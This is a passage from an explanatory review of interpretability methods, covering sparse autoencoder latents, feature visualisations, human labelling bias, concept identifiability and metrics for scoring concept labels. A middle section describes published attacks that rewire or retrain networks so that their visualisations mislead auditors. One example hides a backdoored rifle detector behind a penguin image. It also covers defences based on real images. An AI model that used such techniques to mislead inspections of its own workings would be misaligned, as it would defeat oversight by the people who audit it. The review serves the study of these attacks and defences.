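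Most latents did well, but of the 1,347 that an automatic test had rated as clearly interpretable, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that responded to a fifth or fewer. About 6% of the latents that looked good were therefore unreliable. The true share might be higher, because the study left out rare latents and those that didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples. This removed about four fifths of the latents sampled from this SAE.

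Tian and colleagues tested whether the scores were low because the language model had written unsuitable passages. They asked people to compare passages with a latent's activating examples, without telling them where each passage came from. People rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it, so the low scores were mostly due to the latents.

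One known cause is absorption. SAE training favours sparsity, so a latent for mathematics may stay inactive whenever a more specific latent for algebra is active. The mathematics latent's top examples are still coherent, but anyone who uses it to find mathematical texts will miss the algebra. Average sensitivity was also lower in wider SAEs, so adding latents may make this problem worse.

### Generated images can show something else

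Feature visualisations are images generated by an optimiser, which starts from noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise a unit's activation. The optimiser can produce whatever image activates the unit most, without anyone having to choose a dataset. But these images look nothing like photographs, and a network can process them differently.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, exploited this difference. They took a unit F in Inception-V1 that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to donuts. They then trained a small detector E to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the optimiser's images, and wired the three into a new unit A. In simplified form, with k a very large number:

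A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E is 1. The first term is then zero because D − k is far below zero, and the second term is F, so the new unit responds to feathers like the old one. During optimisation, E is 0, which removes F and leaves only D. The optimiser therefore draws a donut for a unit that ignores donuts in photographs. A similar circuit made units display the Mona Lisa. When Geirhos and colleagues changed the visualisations of the whole last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Occasional mistakes by the detector caused this drop.

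Their second method needs no detector. Generated images usually activate a unit much more than any photograph does, so they added units that switch on only when activation exceeds the range that photographs produce. In one layer of ResNet-50, all 512 units then had nearly identical visualisations, and accuracy did not change.

An auditor could find these extra parts by examining the network's architecture. In *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024, revised January 2026), Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues removed that clue by changing only the network's existing weights. The optimiser starts near random noise and changes the image step by step to increase the activation. The attackers retrain the network so that the gradient along the route from the noise to a picture of their choice always points towards that picture. A second training term keeps the activations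 for real photographs close to their old values.

In the main example, a weapon detector had learned from deliberately false labels to classify assault rifles as harmless. Before the attack, the visualisation of the detector's rifle direction clearly showed a rifle, which could have alerted an auditor. After the attack, it showed a penguin, although the direction still separated rifles from other images perfectly and the detector recognised 98% of other weapons, compared with 99% before.

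Bareeva and colleagues also propose looking at real images as a defence. Of all the photographs that appeared in the rifle direction's top 100 before or after the attack, 84% appeared in both lists, and none of the top 100 afterwards showed a penguin. For another attacked unit the overlap was 56%, but the top images still mostly showed the right thing. This defence works because the attack was designed not to change how the model responds to photographs. Bareeva and colleagues note that Nanfack and colleagues had already used retraining to change which real images rank highest, so an attacker who expects this check could try to defeat it.

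Most people who study a network have no reason to suspect sabotage, so it matters more how visualisations behave in ordinary networks. For each layer of Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations caused by a class's visualisation with those caused by photographs of the same class. They scaled the similarity so that two photographs of one class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the network processed a generated cat and a photographed cat about as differently as it would a photographed pizza and a photographed cat.

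They also proved that little can be learned about a function from its extremes alone. Two units can both respond most to the same image, say an apple, and least to the same other image, while one responds strongly to everything red and the other to almost nothing but that apple. Without strong assumptions about the network, no method of predicting a unit's response to other images from those two is guaranteed to do better than always guessing halfway between its highest and lowest activation.

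This result describes a worst case, which real units are not. In the experiment by Borowski and colleagues, generated images helped people predict a unit's responses. Geirhos and colleagues consider such images useful for exploring a network but not for confirming a hypothesis about it. Researchers still use them to confirm hypotheses. *Probing the Probes* (2025), for example, uses generated images for concepts such as "pool table" and "horse" as a sign that the concept vectors match their names.

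### People tend to agree with what they are shown

In O'Mahony and colleagues' study, people almost always accepted the suggested label. We can't tell how impressive that is without knowing how often they would have accepted a wrong label.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) showed people a photograph of a bird, a classifier's prediction and a heatmap explaining it, and asked whether the prediction was right. Participants accepted 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. With three other kinds of explanation, participants still accepted between 54% and 63% of the wrong predictions. These explanations concerned single predictions, but the task resembles approving a concept label, because in both cases a person decides whether to accept a claim after seeing a picture offered in support of it.

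Kim and colleagues reduced this confirmation bias by showing four predictions with their heatmaps side by side, without the species names, so that participants had to compare the explanations and couldn't rely on what they knew about birds. Participants picked the correct species 71% of the time when the classifier had been right, but only 26% of the time when it had been wrong, about the same as guessing.

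People also find themes where there are none. Bolukbasi and colleagues mixed sets of ten random sentences in with the sets of top sentences and didn't tell the two annotators which were which. At least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets, and both did in 4. The annotators weren't imagining everything, though, since they agreed on a pattern in about 80% of the real sets and 14% of the random ones.

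Blinding also helps when researchers judge their own methods. Bricken and colleagues had an evaluator score latents and neurons without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored zero, and the latents scored much higher. This comparison is more convincing than a selection of good latents because the evaluator's hopes for the new method could not easily influence the scores.

Studies of label quality can include labels that are certainly wrong. In some trials, *Concept Induction using LLMs* (2024) offered a list of random words as one of the explanations, so anyone who preferred it was probably not paying attention. Labels borrowed from other concepts would be a harder control, since they sound like something a network might detect.

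A study that tests whether explanations teach people anything should give a control group something to look at too, because any extra picture might make people pay more attention. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) gave one group real explanations, one group none, and a third group a map of visually striking regions that had nothing to do with the model. *VisionLogic* (2025) follows a similar design and also draws the concepts from several discovery methods with the same kind of box, so that no method does better just because its pictures are neater. Such controls can change a study's conclusions, as they did in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021), a study of models that answer questions about a text, when it added conditions in which people couldn't rely on their prior beliefs.

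People who see concept explanations can do worse than if they had guessed. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), participants had to work out which properties a classifier relied on. Those who saw concept explanations answered correctly 31.7% of the time, while random answers would have scored 50%.

### Missing concepts, and too many to look at

A viewer can only judge the concepts a method returns. If a method explains the gull classifier with beaks, wings and feathers, each set of images may look perfect, but none will show that the network depends mostly on the water. Some methods that produce convincing images turn out to be unfaithful when researchers test them against the model's outputs.

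A quantitative metric can at least show that the concepts leave something out. Grobrügge and colleagues collect whatever their concepts don't cover in a leftover subspace and calculate how much of the network's weight for a class lies there. In their illustrative example, the concepts have a completeness of 0.66, so about a third remains unexplained. A viewer looking only at the concepts would not know that this third exists, though the score does not identify what is in it.

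SAEs have the opposite problem, because they produce far more latents than anyone can examine. At one minute per latent, the million latents in the SAE that Tian and colleagues tested would keep one person busy for about eight years of full-time work. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* calls manual interpretation infeasible at this scale and hands the job to language models. (People can also take in only so many concepts at once, however good each one is.)

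Careful ratings cost even more. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people check one label against all 50,000 images would cost about $600. Their sampling method reduced this to $0.72 per label, but checking a million labels would still cost $720,000.

If someone inspects 400 latents drawn at random from an SAE, the share that look coherent will usually be within five percentage points of the share in the whole SAE. That is enough to compare two SAEs that differ clearly, but it isn't enough for someone who wants to rely on a particular latent, because that latent is almost certainly not in the sample.

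### What inspection still catches

Defenders of inspection can reply that people are good at rejecting concepts that don't hold together. Tian and colleagues included 16 passages written for unrelated latents in their blinded comparison, and the annotators rated every one as unrelated or only weakly related. In the same study, some latents with high sensitivity scored poorly on an automatic test of interpretability, but most of them made sense when the researchers read the examples. Tian and colleagues attribute the poor scores to noise in the test.

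Inspection also reveals concepts that no label list contains, such as the human hands that Grobrügge and colleagues found for "tailed frog". Bolukbasi and colleagues discovered the interpretability illusion by reading the top sentences from a second dataset. Several of the failures in this section come from looking at too few inputs and can often be fixed by looking at more.

A viewer can still reject a real concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that a sentence usually involves several concepts, so the top sentences for a meaningful direction may share some other theme or none at all. Viewers may also lack the expertise to recognise a concept. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge, so a latent that tracks a fine legal distinction could look incoherent to people without legal training.

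## Why is explanation quality hard to put into a number?

A score would not depend on whether a viewer knows the law. But scoring an explanation requires something to compare it with, and often there is no single right answer. Several sets of directions, at different levels of detail, can usually describe the same activations, and two people can reasonably prefer different ones.

### Two descriptions of the same activations

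Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the network represents stripes along the first and redness along the second. Now turn both directions by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Every image gets two new readings:

| Image | Stripes | Redness | First rotated direction | Second rotated direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 4 | 0 | 2.83 | −2.83 |
| Tomato | 0 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
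| Red-striped shirt | 4 | 4 | 5.66 | 0 |

The new readings keep all the information in the original activations. For the zebra, 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) − 2.83 × (−0.71, 0.71) gives the original activations, (4, 0), and the same method works for the other images. But only the original directions match concepts that people have names for. The first rotated direction responds to both stripes and redness, and the second measures how much more red than striped an image is.

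In general, we can write the activations as h = Vz, where the columns of V are the concept directions and z lists how much of each concept the input contains. For any invertible matrix R, meaning one whose effect another matrix can undo,

h = Vz = (VR)(R⁻¹z)

so the directions VR with the amounts R⁻¹z describe the activations exactly as well. There are infinitely many such matrices, and some of them stretch or skew the directions instead of just turning them. Reconstruction error can't tell the descriptions apart. Neither can the network's output, as long as all the directions stay in place, because the next layer receives the same activations either way.

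Something else has to break the tie, and sparsity is a popular choice. For the three images above, the original directions need four nonzero readings and the rotated ones need five, so sparsity favours the right answer. But suppose the collection consists of one zebra and 99 red-striped shirts. The original directions then need 199 nonzero readings and the rotated ones only 101. Sparsity now favours the wrong answer, because stripes and redness nearly always occur together. (An SAE doesn't allow negative activations, but it could make much the same saving by adding a latent for "red stripes".)

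### More data does not settle the question

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, in general, no number of images is enough to make the correct directions stand out. They studied networks that compress images into a few numbers, each meant to track one factor behind the images, such as an object's shape or position.

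Their theorem shows that any set of statistically independent factors can be transformed in infinitely many ways so that each new factor depends on all the old ones but the distribution of images stays exactly the same. A method that uses only images therefore cannot identify which set produced them. Any representation it finds that is disentangled with respect to one set is entangled with respect to the other.

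For example, when two factors follow the same bell curve, plotting one against the other gives a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, and real data may be easier to handle. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the structure of real images may lead some models to the right solution without any labels. But the method then needs built-in assumptions that fit the data.

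Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images with 50 random seeds for each setting. The seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors, so someone without labels would have had no dependable number for choosing among them.

### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

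Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, asked what conditions are sufficient for concept discovery to have a unique answer when concepts are directions in an existing network. They call a discovery method identifiable if it is guaranteed to return the components that generated the data, apart from their order and scale. They regard this as a minimum requirement, because there is little reason to trust a method on unknown components if it can't recover known ones.

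Leemann and colleagues adapted two classical results. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions with uncorrelated readings, recovers the true components if they are uncorrelated, differ in how much they vary, and lie at right angles in activation space. Leemann and colleagues consider the right angles unlikely in practice. Independent component analysis (ICA) allows any angles, but the components must be fully independent and at most one of them may follow a bell curve.

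The shape of the distribution determines whether a search for independent readings can find the original axes. If stripes and redness vary independently and evenly between 0 and 4, the images fill a square. The square stands on one corner when plotted along the rotated directions. When the first rotated reading is at its maximum of 5.66, the second must be 0, but when the first is 2.83, the second can be anything from −2.83 to 2.83. The rotated readings therefore depend on each other, so the search finds the original axes. A round cloud has the same shape along every rotated pair of axes, so the search can't tell which pair is the original.

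This is consistent with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which also holds for the square. They allow curved scramblings of the factors, whereas the result from Leemann and colleagues depends heavily on the assumption that each component is a straight direction in the network.

Real concepts are often not independent. Leemann and colleagues give the example of a classifier that mislabeled a traffic light at night as a jack-o'-lantern, because most jack-o'-lanterns in its training images appeared against dark backgrounds. They therefore proved two further theorems that allow correlated concepts and rely on how concepts change the image. Both require the network to encode the components as directions and to be unaffected by every other change in the image.

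The first theorem applies if each component affects its own pixels, as a bird's wings and head do. Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) then recovers the components by searching for directions that depend on separate parts of the image. The second theorem, for independent mechanism analysis (IMA), allows the affected pixels to overlap, but the changes must be at right angles to each other when each is written as a list of pixel values. The relative strength of the components' effects must also vary between images. Otherwise, a method might return "left sky" and "right sky" when "upper sky" and "lower sky" would fit equally well.

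Leemann and colleagues first checked the theorems on artificial images that met one set of conditions and broke the other. Each method recovered the components perfectly where its conditions held and failed where they didn't. They then used Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes with six known factors, and made two of the factors correlated. They scored how well the directions matched the true factors from 0 to 1, where 1 means that each direction predicts exactly one factor and each factor is predicted by exactly one direction.

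The best-known result is the largest gain, 29%, which came from one autoencoder trained on scenes with correlated floor and background colours. DMA raised its score from 0.497 to 0.641. Across all twelve combinations of autoencoder and correlated pair, the median gain was 8%, and in one the score fell by 22%.

In a test on a small classifier, ICA scored 0.65 and DMA 0.37 when the factors were uncorrelated. When two factors were strongly correlated, DMA scored between 0.39 and 0.44, ahead of ICA at 0.31 to 0.41. The better method therefore depends on whether the concepts are correlated, which is hard to check without already knowing the concepts.

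In their last experiment, Leemann and colleagues used photographs of birds and a standard classifier. Their first concept runs clearly from black birds to white ones. They could not compute the score because nobody knows the components that generate a photograph of a bird, so they compared the concepts with annotated attributes instead. They also acknowledge that real images rarely meet the conditions of their theorems exactly.

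### Sparsity as the tie-breaker

Four components in a four-dimensional space is an easy case. In superposition, there are more concepts than dimensions, and the theorems above don't cover this. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that sparsity can still make the features identifiable, even when their number is unknown. The theorem requires that each input contain only a few features and sets further conditions on how the features occur. When the data violate these conditions, isolating individual features becomes much harder or impossible.

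*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that an SAE can still return a reconstruction when the features break its assumptions, and this happens without any warning. Adding latents provides more candidate directions but doesn't show that any of them are the model's own features.

Even a correct list of directions may not be enough to determine the explanation. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs can have identical directions and equally good reconstructions, yet activate different latents for the same input. For example, three latents might have directions for stripes (1, 0), redness (0, 1) and red stripes (0.71, 0.71). An image with activations (4, 2) can then be reconstructed as 4 of stripes plus 2 of redness, or as 2 of stripes plus 2.83 of red stripes. Both reconstructions are exact and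 use two latents, but a user could draw different conclusions from them about whether the image is red.

Nelson and colleagues also proved that the readings become nearly unique if concepts that occur together point in sufficiently different directions. Red stripes fail this condition because their direction lies in the same plane as the directions for stripes and redness. The concepts must also occur in varied enough combinations, so that no two always appear together.

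### Do repeated runs agree?

Nobody can check a real network's SAE against the true concepts, so Nelson and colleagues propose comparing it with another SAE trained in the same way. If the two SAEs disagree, at least one of them must have failed to recover the true concepts.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm then paired each latent with one in the other SAE so that the average similarity was as high as possible. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

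SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents, while SAEs with 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B shared only 30%. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a typical run's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of these one-off latents look fine. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 on an automatic test. Its nearest counterpart in the other run had a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.1. Someone who inspected only one of the SAEs would have no reason to suspect that the other run had produced a different list of latents.

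The disagreement may be less serious than these figures suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents. On average, a latent had a close match in 75% of the other runs. About half of the latents reappeared almost every time and about 10% almost never. (The agreement is higher than in the earlier study partly because these SAEs are smaller and the test compares only decoder directions.)

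Gerasimov and colleagues also found that removing unstable latents harmed the reconstruction less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable latents to account for their being active less often. Many of the unstable latents respond to word fragments or punctuation.

The unstable latents occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a possible explanation on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions, of which 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the latents they learned for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is the rotation problem again, because each run found roughly the same plane but different directions within it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable latent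 in a real model.

Instability is a useful warning sign. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although an automatic test of the latents' descriptions could still give high scores. But extra training doesn't eliminate instability. The share of unstable latents levelled off at about 8%, even after 10 billion tokens.

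A method can give the same explanation on every run and still be wrong. PCA finds the same directions every time it is run on the same data, but in the Shapes3D experiments by Leemann and colleagues, those directions matched the true factors less well than the autoencoder's own axes in all twelve combinations. Designers can also gain stability by giving up accuracy. The simplest SAE design that Gerasimov and colleagues tested had almost no unstable latents, but it accounted for 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for a less stable design of similar sparsity. Agreement between runs is therefore not enough to show that an explanation is right, although a low agreement score can be evidence against it.

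### How many concepts are there?

Two runs can also divide a concept at different levels of detail, just as O'Mahony and colleagues' underwater neuron yielded one concept or two depending on the merging threshold. Neither count is wrong, because scuba divers and coral are both underwater but are different things.

If concepts had a natural smallest unit, the correct count would be the number of those units. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) tested whether SAEs find such units. In the paper, a set of units is canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

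To test completeness, Leask and colleagues moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. If the error falls, the latent adds information the smaller SAE lacked, and if it rises, the smaller SAE already covered that information and now includes it twice. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half that size, including one for the phrase "make sure", so the smaller SAE was incomplete. But the threshold between new and familiar latents is a judgment. They set it at a cosine similarity of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, after exploring the data.

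A larger SAE isn't necessarily more complete, because its latents may represent combinations of concepts. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, an SAE could cover them with six latents, two of which would be active for a blue square. With nine latents, one for each combination, only one would need to be active at a time. SAE training favours fewer active latents, so a large SAE may learn "blue square" and have no latent for "blue".

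Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. The second SAE rewrote each of 49,152 latents as a sum of about four units from a list of 2,304. The latent for Albert Einstein split into units for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test these splits, the researchers asked a language model which of five latents matched a set of units. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

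This is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, although the splits are incomplete, since the second SAE accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions. People also don't usually want atomic concepts. "Einstein" is arguably a more useful name for a concept than "famous, German, scientific and starting with E". Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of size is subjective and should depend on the task. They tested only two language models and no very large SAEs.

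Some concepts may have no natural pieces at all. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a circle and colours on a curved surface. When they moved the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the model's predictions changed gradually too. A few latents can jointly span the whole circle, or many latents can each cover a short arc, and the arcs can start anywhere. Two runs could then learn different latents and describe the same circle equally well. (*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that compressing ordinary one-dimensional features can also produce a circle, so researchers still dispute this interpretation.)

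Granularity also biases the scores. Narrower groups of images tend to be more alike, so a measure of coherence favours splitting "underwater" into divers and coral, and then coral into yellow and red. In the extreme case, a separate concept for every photograph would be perfectly coherent but explain nothing. A measure that rewards covering the activations with few concepts favours broader concepts instead. Any single number that combines the two measures has to weight them, and the weighting determines which level of detail scores highest.

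### Whose concepts?

In the rotation example, the original directions seemed obviously right because people have words for stripes and redness. But sometimes people have words for both the original and the rotated directions. Suppose a network represents the width and height of windows. Rotating these directions by 45 degrees gives one proportional to width plus height and another proportional to height minus width, which correspond roughly to "size" and "tallness". A glazier would probably prefer the original pair, but a designer might prefer the rotated one.

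Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) argue in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* that a representation is interpretable only if it lets a machine communicate with a specific person, so their definition depends on who that person is. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial", for example, while a patient would find it meaningless.

They describe a game in which the person has a knob for each of their own concepts and can see the machine's readings. The person turns one knob at a time and tries to work out which reading should carry that concept's name. In the simplest case, where the knobs don't affect each other, the machine is aligned with the person if it meets two conditions:

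- Each machine reading depends on only one of the person's concepts. Turning the other knobs leaves it unchanged.
- As the person turns the right knob up, the reading on average always rises or always falls.

Disentanglement covers only the first condition. A reading might depend only on temperature but change so erratically as the temperature rises that no one could tell hot from cold. Alignment also allows several readings to track the same concept. A machine that shows temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit is still aligned, because the person can give both readings the same name.

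Under the definition, the rotated representation of the windows fails for the glazier, because turning the width knob changes both "size" and "tallness", but it passes for the designer. The original representation passes for the glazier and fails for the designer. Neither person is wrong, and studying the network further would not show which representation is better in general.

A measure that depends on the person receiving the explanation can still be good, because anyone can check the result once they know who that person is. Marconato and colleagues suggest measuring the two conditions separately. For the first, they would change the person's other concepts and measure how far a reading moves. For the second, they would check whether larger changes in a concept go with larger changes in the reading. The machine and the person only need to agree on the concepts used in the explanation.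 For example, explaining why an apple is ripe requires them to agree about "red" but not about "blue".

These tests are hard to run on real data because they require changing one concept while holding the others fixed, which is easy in a computer-generated scene but usually impossible in a photograph. Some concepts also affect each other. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so changing the temperature should change the values of both concepts. Marconato and colleagues extend their definition to such cases, but they know of no existing metric that handles them.

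Their definition also changes what counts as a reference. Leemann and colleagues compare directions with the components that generated the data. For an apple, those components include biochemical processes that most people have never heard of, while "redness" is something people find useful to notice. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Is Disentanglement all you need?* that annotators usually label the factors they perceive rather than the ones that produced the data, so even a carefully labelled set of photographs reflects the annotators' concepts.

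Ideally, the person whose understanding matters would supply the labels, but that takes a lot of work. Marconato and colleagues consider using crowd workers or language models instead, but crowd workers may lack the expertise, and a language model's labels may mix several people's meanings of a word. They suggest starting with these general labels and then asking the person to correct the concepts that fit worst. Finding those concepts would require estimating alignment before the person has labelled everything, which they leave as an open problem.

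## Can human concept labels serve as ground truth?

Tens of thousands of photographs already have general-purpose labels of the kind Marconato and colleagues would start from. These labels can be used to test whether a unit has been named well. If a unit responds wherever annotators marked a dog and nowhere else, "dog" is a good name for it, regardless of how its top images look.

### Matching units to labelled regions

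*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automated this test. The researchers merged several annotated datasets into Broden, which covers about 1,200 concepts ranging from colours and textures to object parts and whole scenes. Annotators had marked the exact pixels of most objects and parts.

For each unit, Bau and colleagues record the activation at every position in every image and set a threshold that only 0.5% of positions exceed. They enlarge the unit's coarse activation map to the size of the image and mark the pixels above the threshold. They then compare this marked region M with the annotators' region L for each concept, using the intersection over union (IoU):

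IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

The IoU is the number of pixels marked by both the unit and the annotators, divided by the number marked by at least one of them, with each count summed over the dataset. If a unit marks 100 pixels, the annotators mark 100, and 40 of these are the same, the IoU is 40/160, or 0.25. A perfect match scores 1. Each unit takes the label with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect.

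A cutoff of 0.04 sounds very lenient. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises Bau and colleagues for not justifying the cutoff, and points out that few units pass even in the network they rank as most interpretable. The example units on Bau and colleagues' project page score between 0.09 and 0.29.

The scores are low partly because of the activation threshold. If a unit marks 0.5% of the pixels and sky covers 15% of them, even a unit that responds only to sky can score at most 0.5/15, or about 0.03, which is too low to pass. Bau and colleagues report that a different cutoff changes how many units pass but not how the networks rank, so the method is probably safer for comparing networks than for judging a single unit.

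Bau and colleagues also asked people to check the labels by looking at the 15 image patches that most activated each unit and saying whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of the classifier AlexNet, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that other people had written. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden, which has too few colours and textures to describe what most of those units detect.

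Network Dissection replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with 256 randomly rotated directions. The rotated layer contains the same information, but the number of different concepts that matched a direction fell by 80%. Labels can therefore distinguish between the alternatives in the previous section's rotation example, which reconstruction error could not do.

Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators, by contrast, saw a pattern for random directions as often as for neurons. The two studies used different kinds of network and different criteria, since a match with a label has to hold across a whole dataset and not just for the top ten sentences.

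### The choice of formula

IoU is only one way to compare a unit with a label, and other measures can give completely different results. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 100 images in a dataset that show dogs. Another 900 images show other animals, so the label "animal" covers 1,000.

| Label | Share of firing images with the label | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 100/100 = 1 | 100/100 = 1 |
| Animal | 100/100 = 1 | 100/1,000 = 0.1 |

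The middle column is recall. It gives "animal" full marks, just as it did "dog" for the unit that responds only to Dalmatians.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* shows how widespread this problem is. It puts evaluation methods from 19 studies into a common framework, in which each method compares how active a unit is on each input with whether the concept is present in that input. Within this framework, the methods differ only in the formula used for the comparison, the source of the concept labels (such as people or another model), the size of the inputs (whole images, pixels or words), and the dataset.

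The formula can therefore be tested alone. The paper starts from the correct label for a unit and damages it in two ways. The missing-labels test removes each of the concept's labels with probability one half, which makes the concept too specific. The extra-labels test adds the label to randomly chosen inputs until about twice as many have it, which makes the concept too general. A sound metric should give the damaged label a lower score in both cases. The paper counts any drop of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric passes if its score drops for more than 90% of units in both tests, both for real units and for simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

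The table gives the results for real units in vision and language models. Its last column comes from a separate experiment.

| Metric | Units whose score drops after removing labels | Units whose score drops after adding labels | Ranking of known concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall (share of firing inputs with the label) | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision (share of labelled inputs that fire) | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
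| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |

(AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all possible cutoffs.)

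Only five of the study's 18 metrics pass: the last four in the table and the F1-score, which always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. Two others are borderline.

Most failures happen because concepts are rare. If the 100 dogs are part of a dataset of 100,000 images, "dog" has an accuracy of 1. Adding the label to 100 random images makes half the labels wrong, but accuracy only falls to 0.999, because nearly all the images have no dog and no label. IoU falls to 0.5 and correlation to about 0.71. The problem matters a great deal for SAE latents, which are often active on very few inputs.

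Popular shortcuts can also make a good metric less reliable. To save effort, Bricken and colleagues, among others, measured correlation on a mixture of top inputs and random ones. In the paper's version, half the sample consists of top inputs, so the result behaves more like recall and favours vague labels. Using image generators instead favours labels that are too narrow. If someone tests the label "dog" by comparing generated dogs with other images, those other images may contain unlabelled dogs.

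The last column of the table uses units with known concepts, such as those in a classifier's final layer, each of which represents one class. The researchers scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest, with 1 for a perfect ranking. Correlation scored highest. It uses the actual activations, whereas IoU needs a cutoff between active and inactive, and a cutoff that suits all units is hard to find. Precision did almost as well as IoU despite failing a test, so a biased metric can still work if few of the candidate labels benefit from its bias.

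IoU can also measure the benefit of disentangling. If a unit like O'Mahony and colleagues' neuron 35 fires on 100 images of apples and 100 of sports scenes, the label "apple" can score at most 0.5. Splitting the unit perfectly into an apple direction and a sports direction raises the score for "apple" to 1.

### Scoring a whole set of concepts

A set of directions can contain a good match for every label and still be badly disentangled, for example if several directions respond to the same concept. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) proposed a popular score for whole sets, the mutual information gap (MIG). MIG requires a known value of every factor for each image, such as whether the image contains stripes.

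The score is based on how much each reading reveals about each factor. Before we see any reading, our uncertainty about a factor is its entropy H, which is 1 bit for a property that half the images have. The mutual information I is the amount by which a reading reduces this uncertainty. For factor k, let Iₖ⁽¹⁾ be the mutual information of the most informative reading and Iₖ⁽²⁾ that of the runner-up. With K factors,

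MIG = (1/K) Σₖ (Iₖ⁽¹⁾ − Iₖ⁽²⁾) / Hₖ

The score is 1 if one reading reveals everything about each factor and the others reveal nothing.

As an example, the two-neuron layer from the previous section receives four equally common images: the zebra, the tomato, the red-striped shirt and a grey wall with activations (0, 0). The original stripes reading fully determines whether an image has stripes (1 bit), while the redness reading gives no information about it (0 bits). The gap is therefore 1 for stripes. It is also 1 for redness, so the MIG is 1.

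Along the first rotated direction, the shirt has a value of 5.66 and the wall 0, but the zebra and the tomato both have a value of 2.83. This value shows whether an image has stripes for half the images, but leaves both answers equally likely for the other half, so it provides 0.5 bits. The second rotated direction separates the zebra from the tomato but not the shirt from the wall, so it also provides 0.5 bits. The gap is now 0 for both factors, so the MIG is also 0.

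However, the MIG does not penalize a reading for mixing several factors. Suppose one reading is 0 for the wall, 1 for the zebra, 2 for the tomato and 3 for the shirt, while all the other readings are constant. That reading fully determines both stripes and redness, and the others carry no information about either, so the MIG is 1 even though the two factors are entirely mixed together. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such metrics, points out this drawback and describes a variant that corrects for it.

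### When concepts occur together

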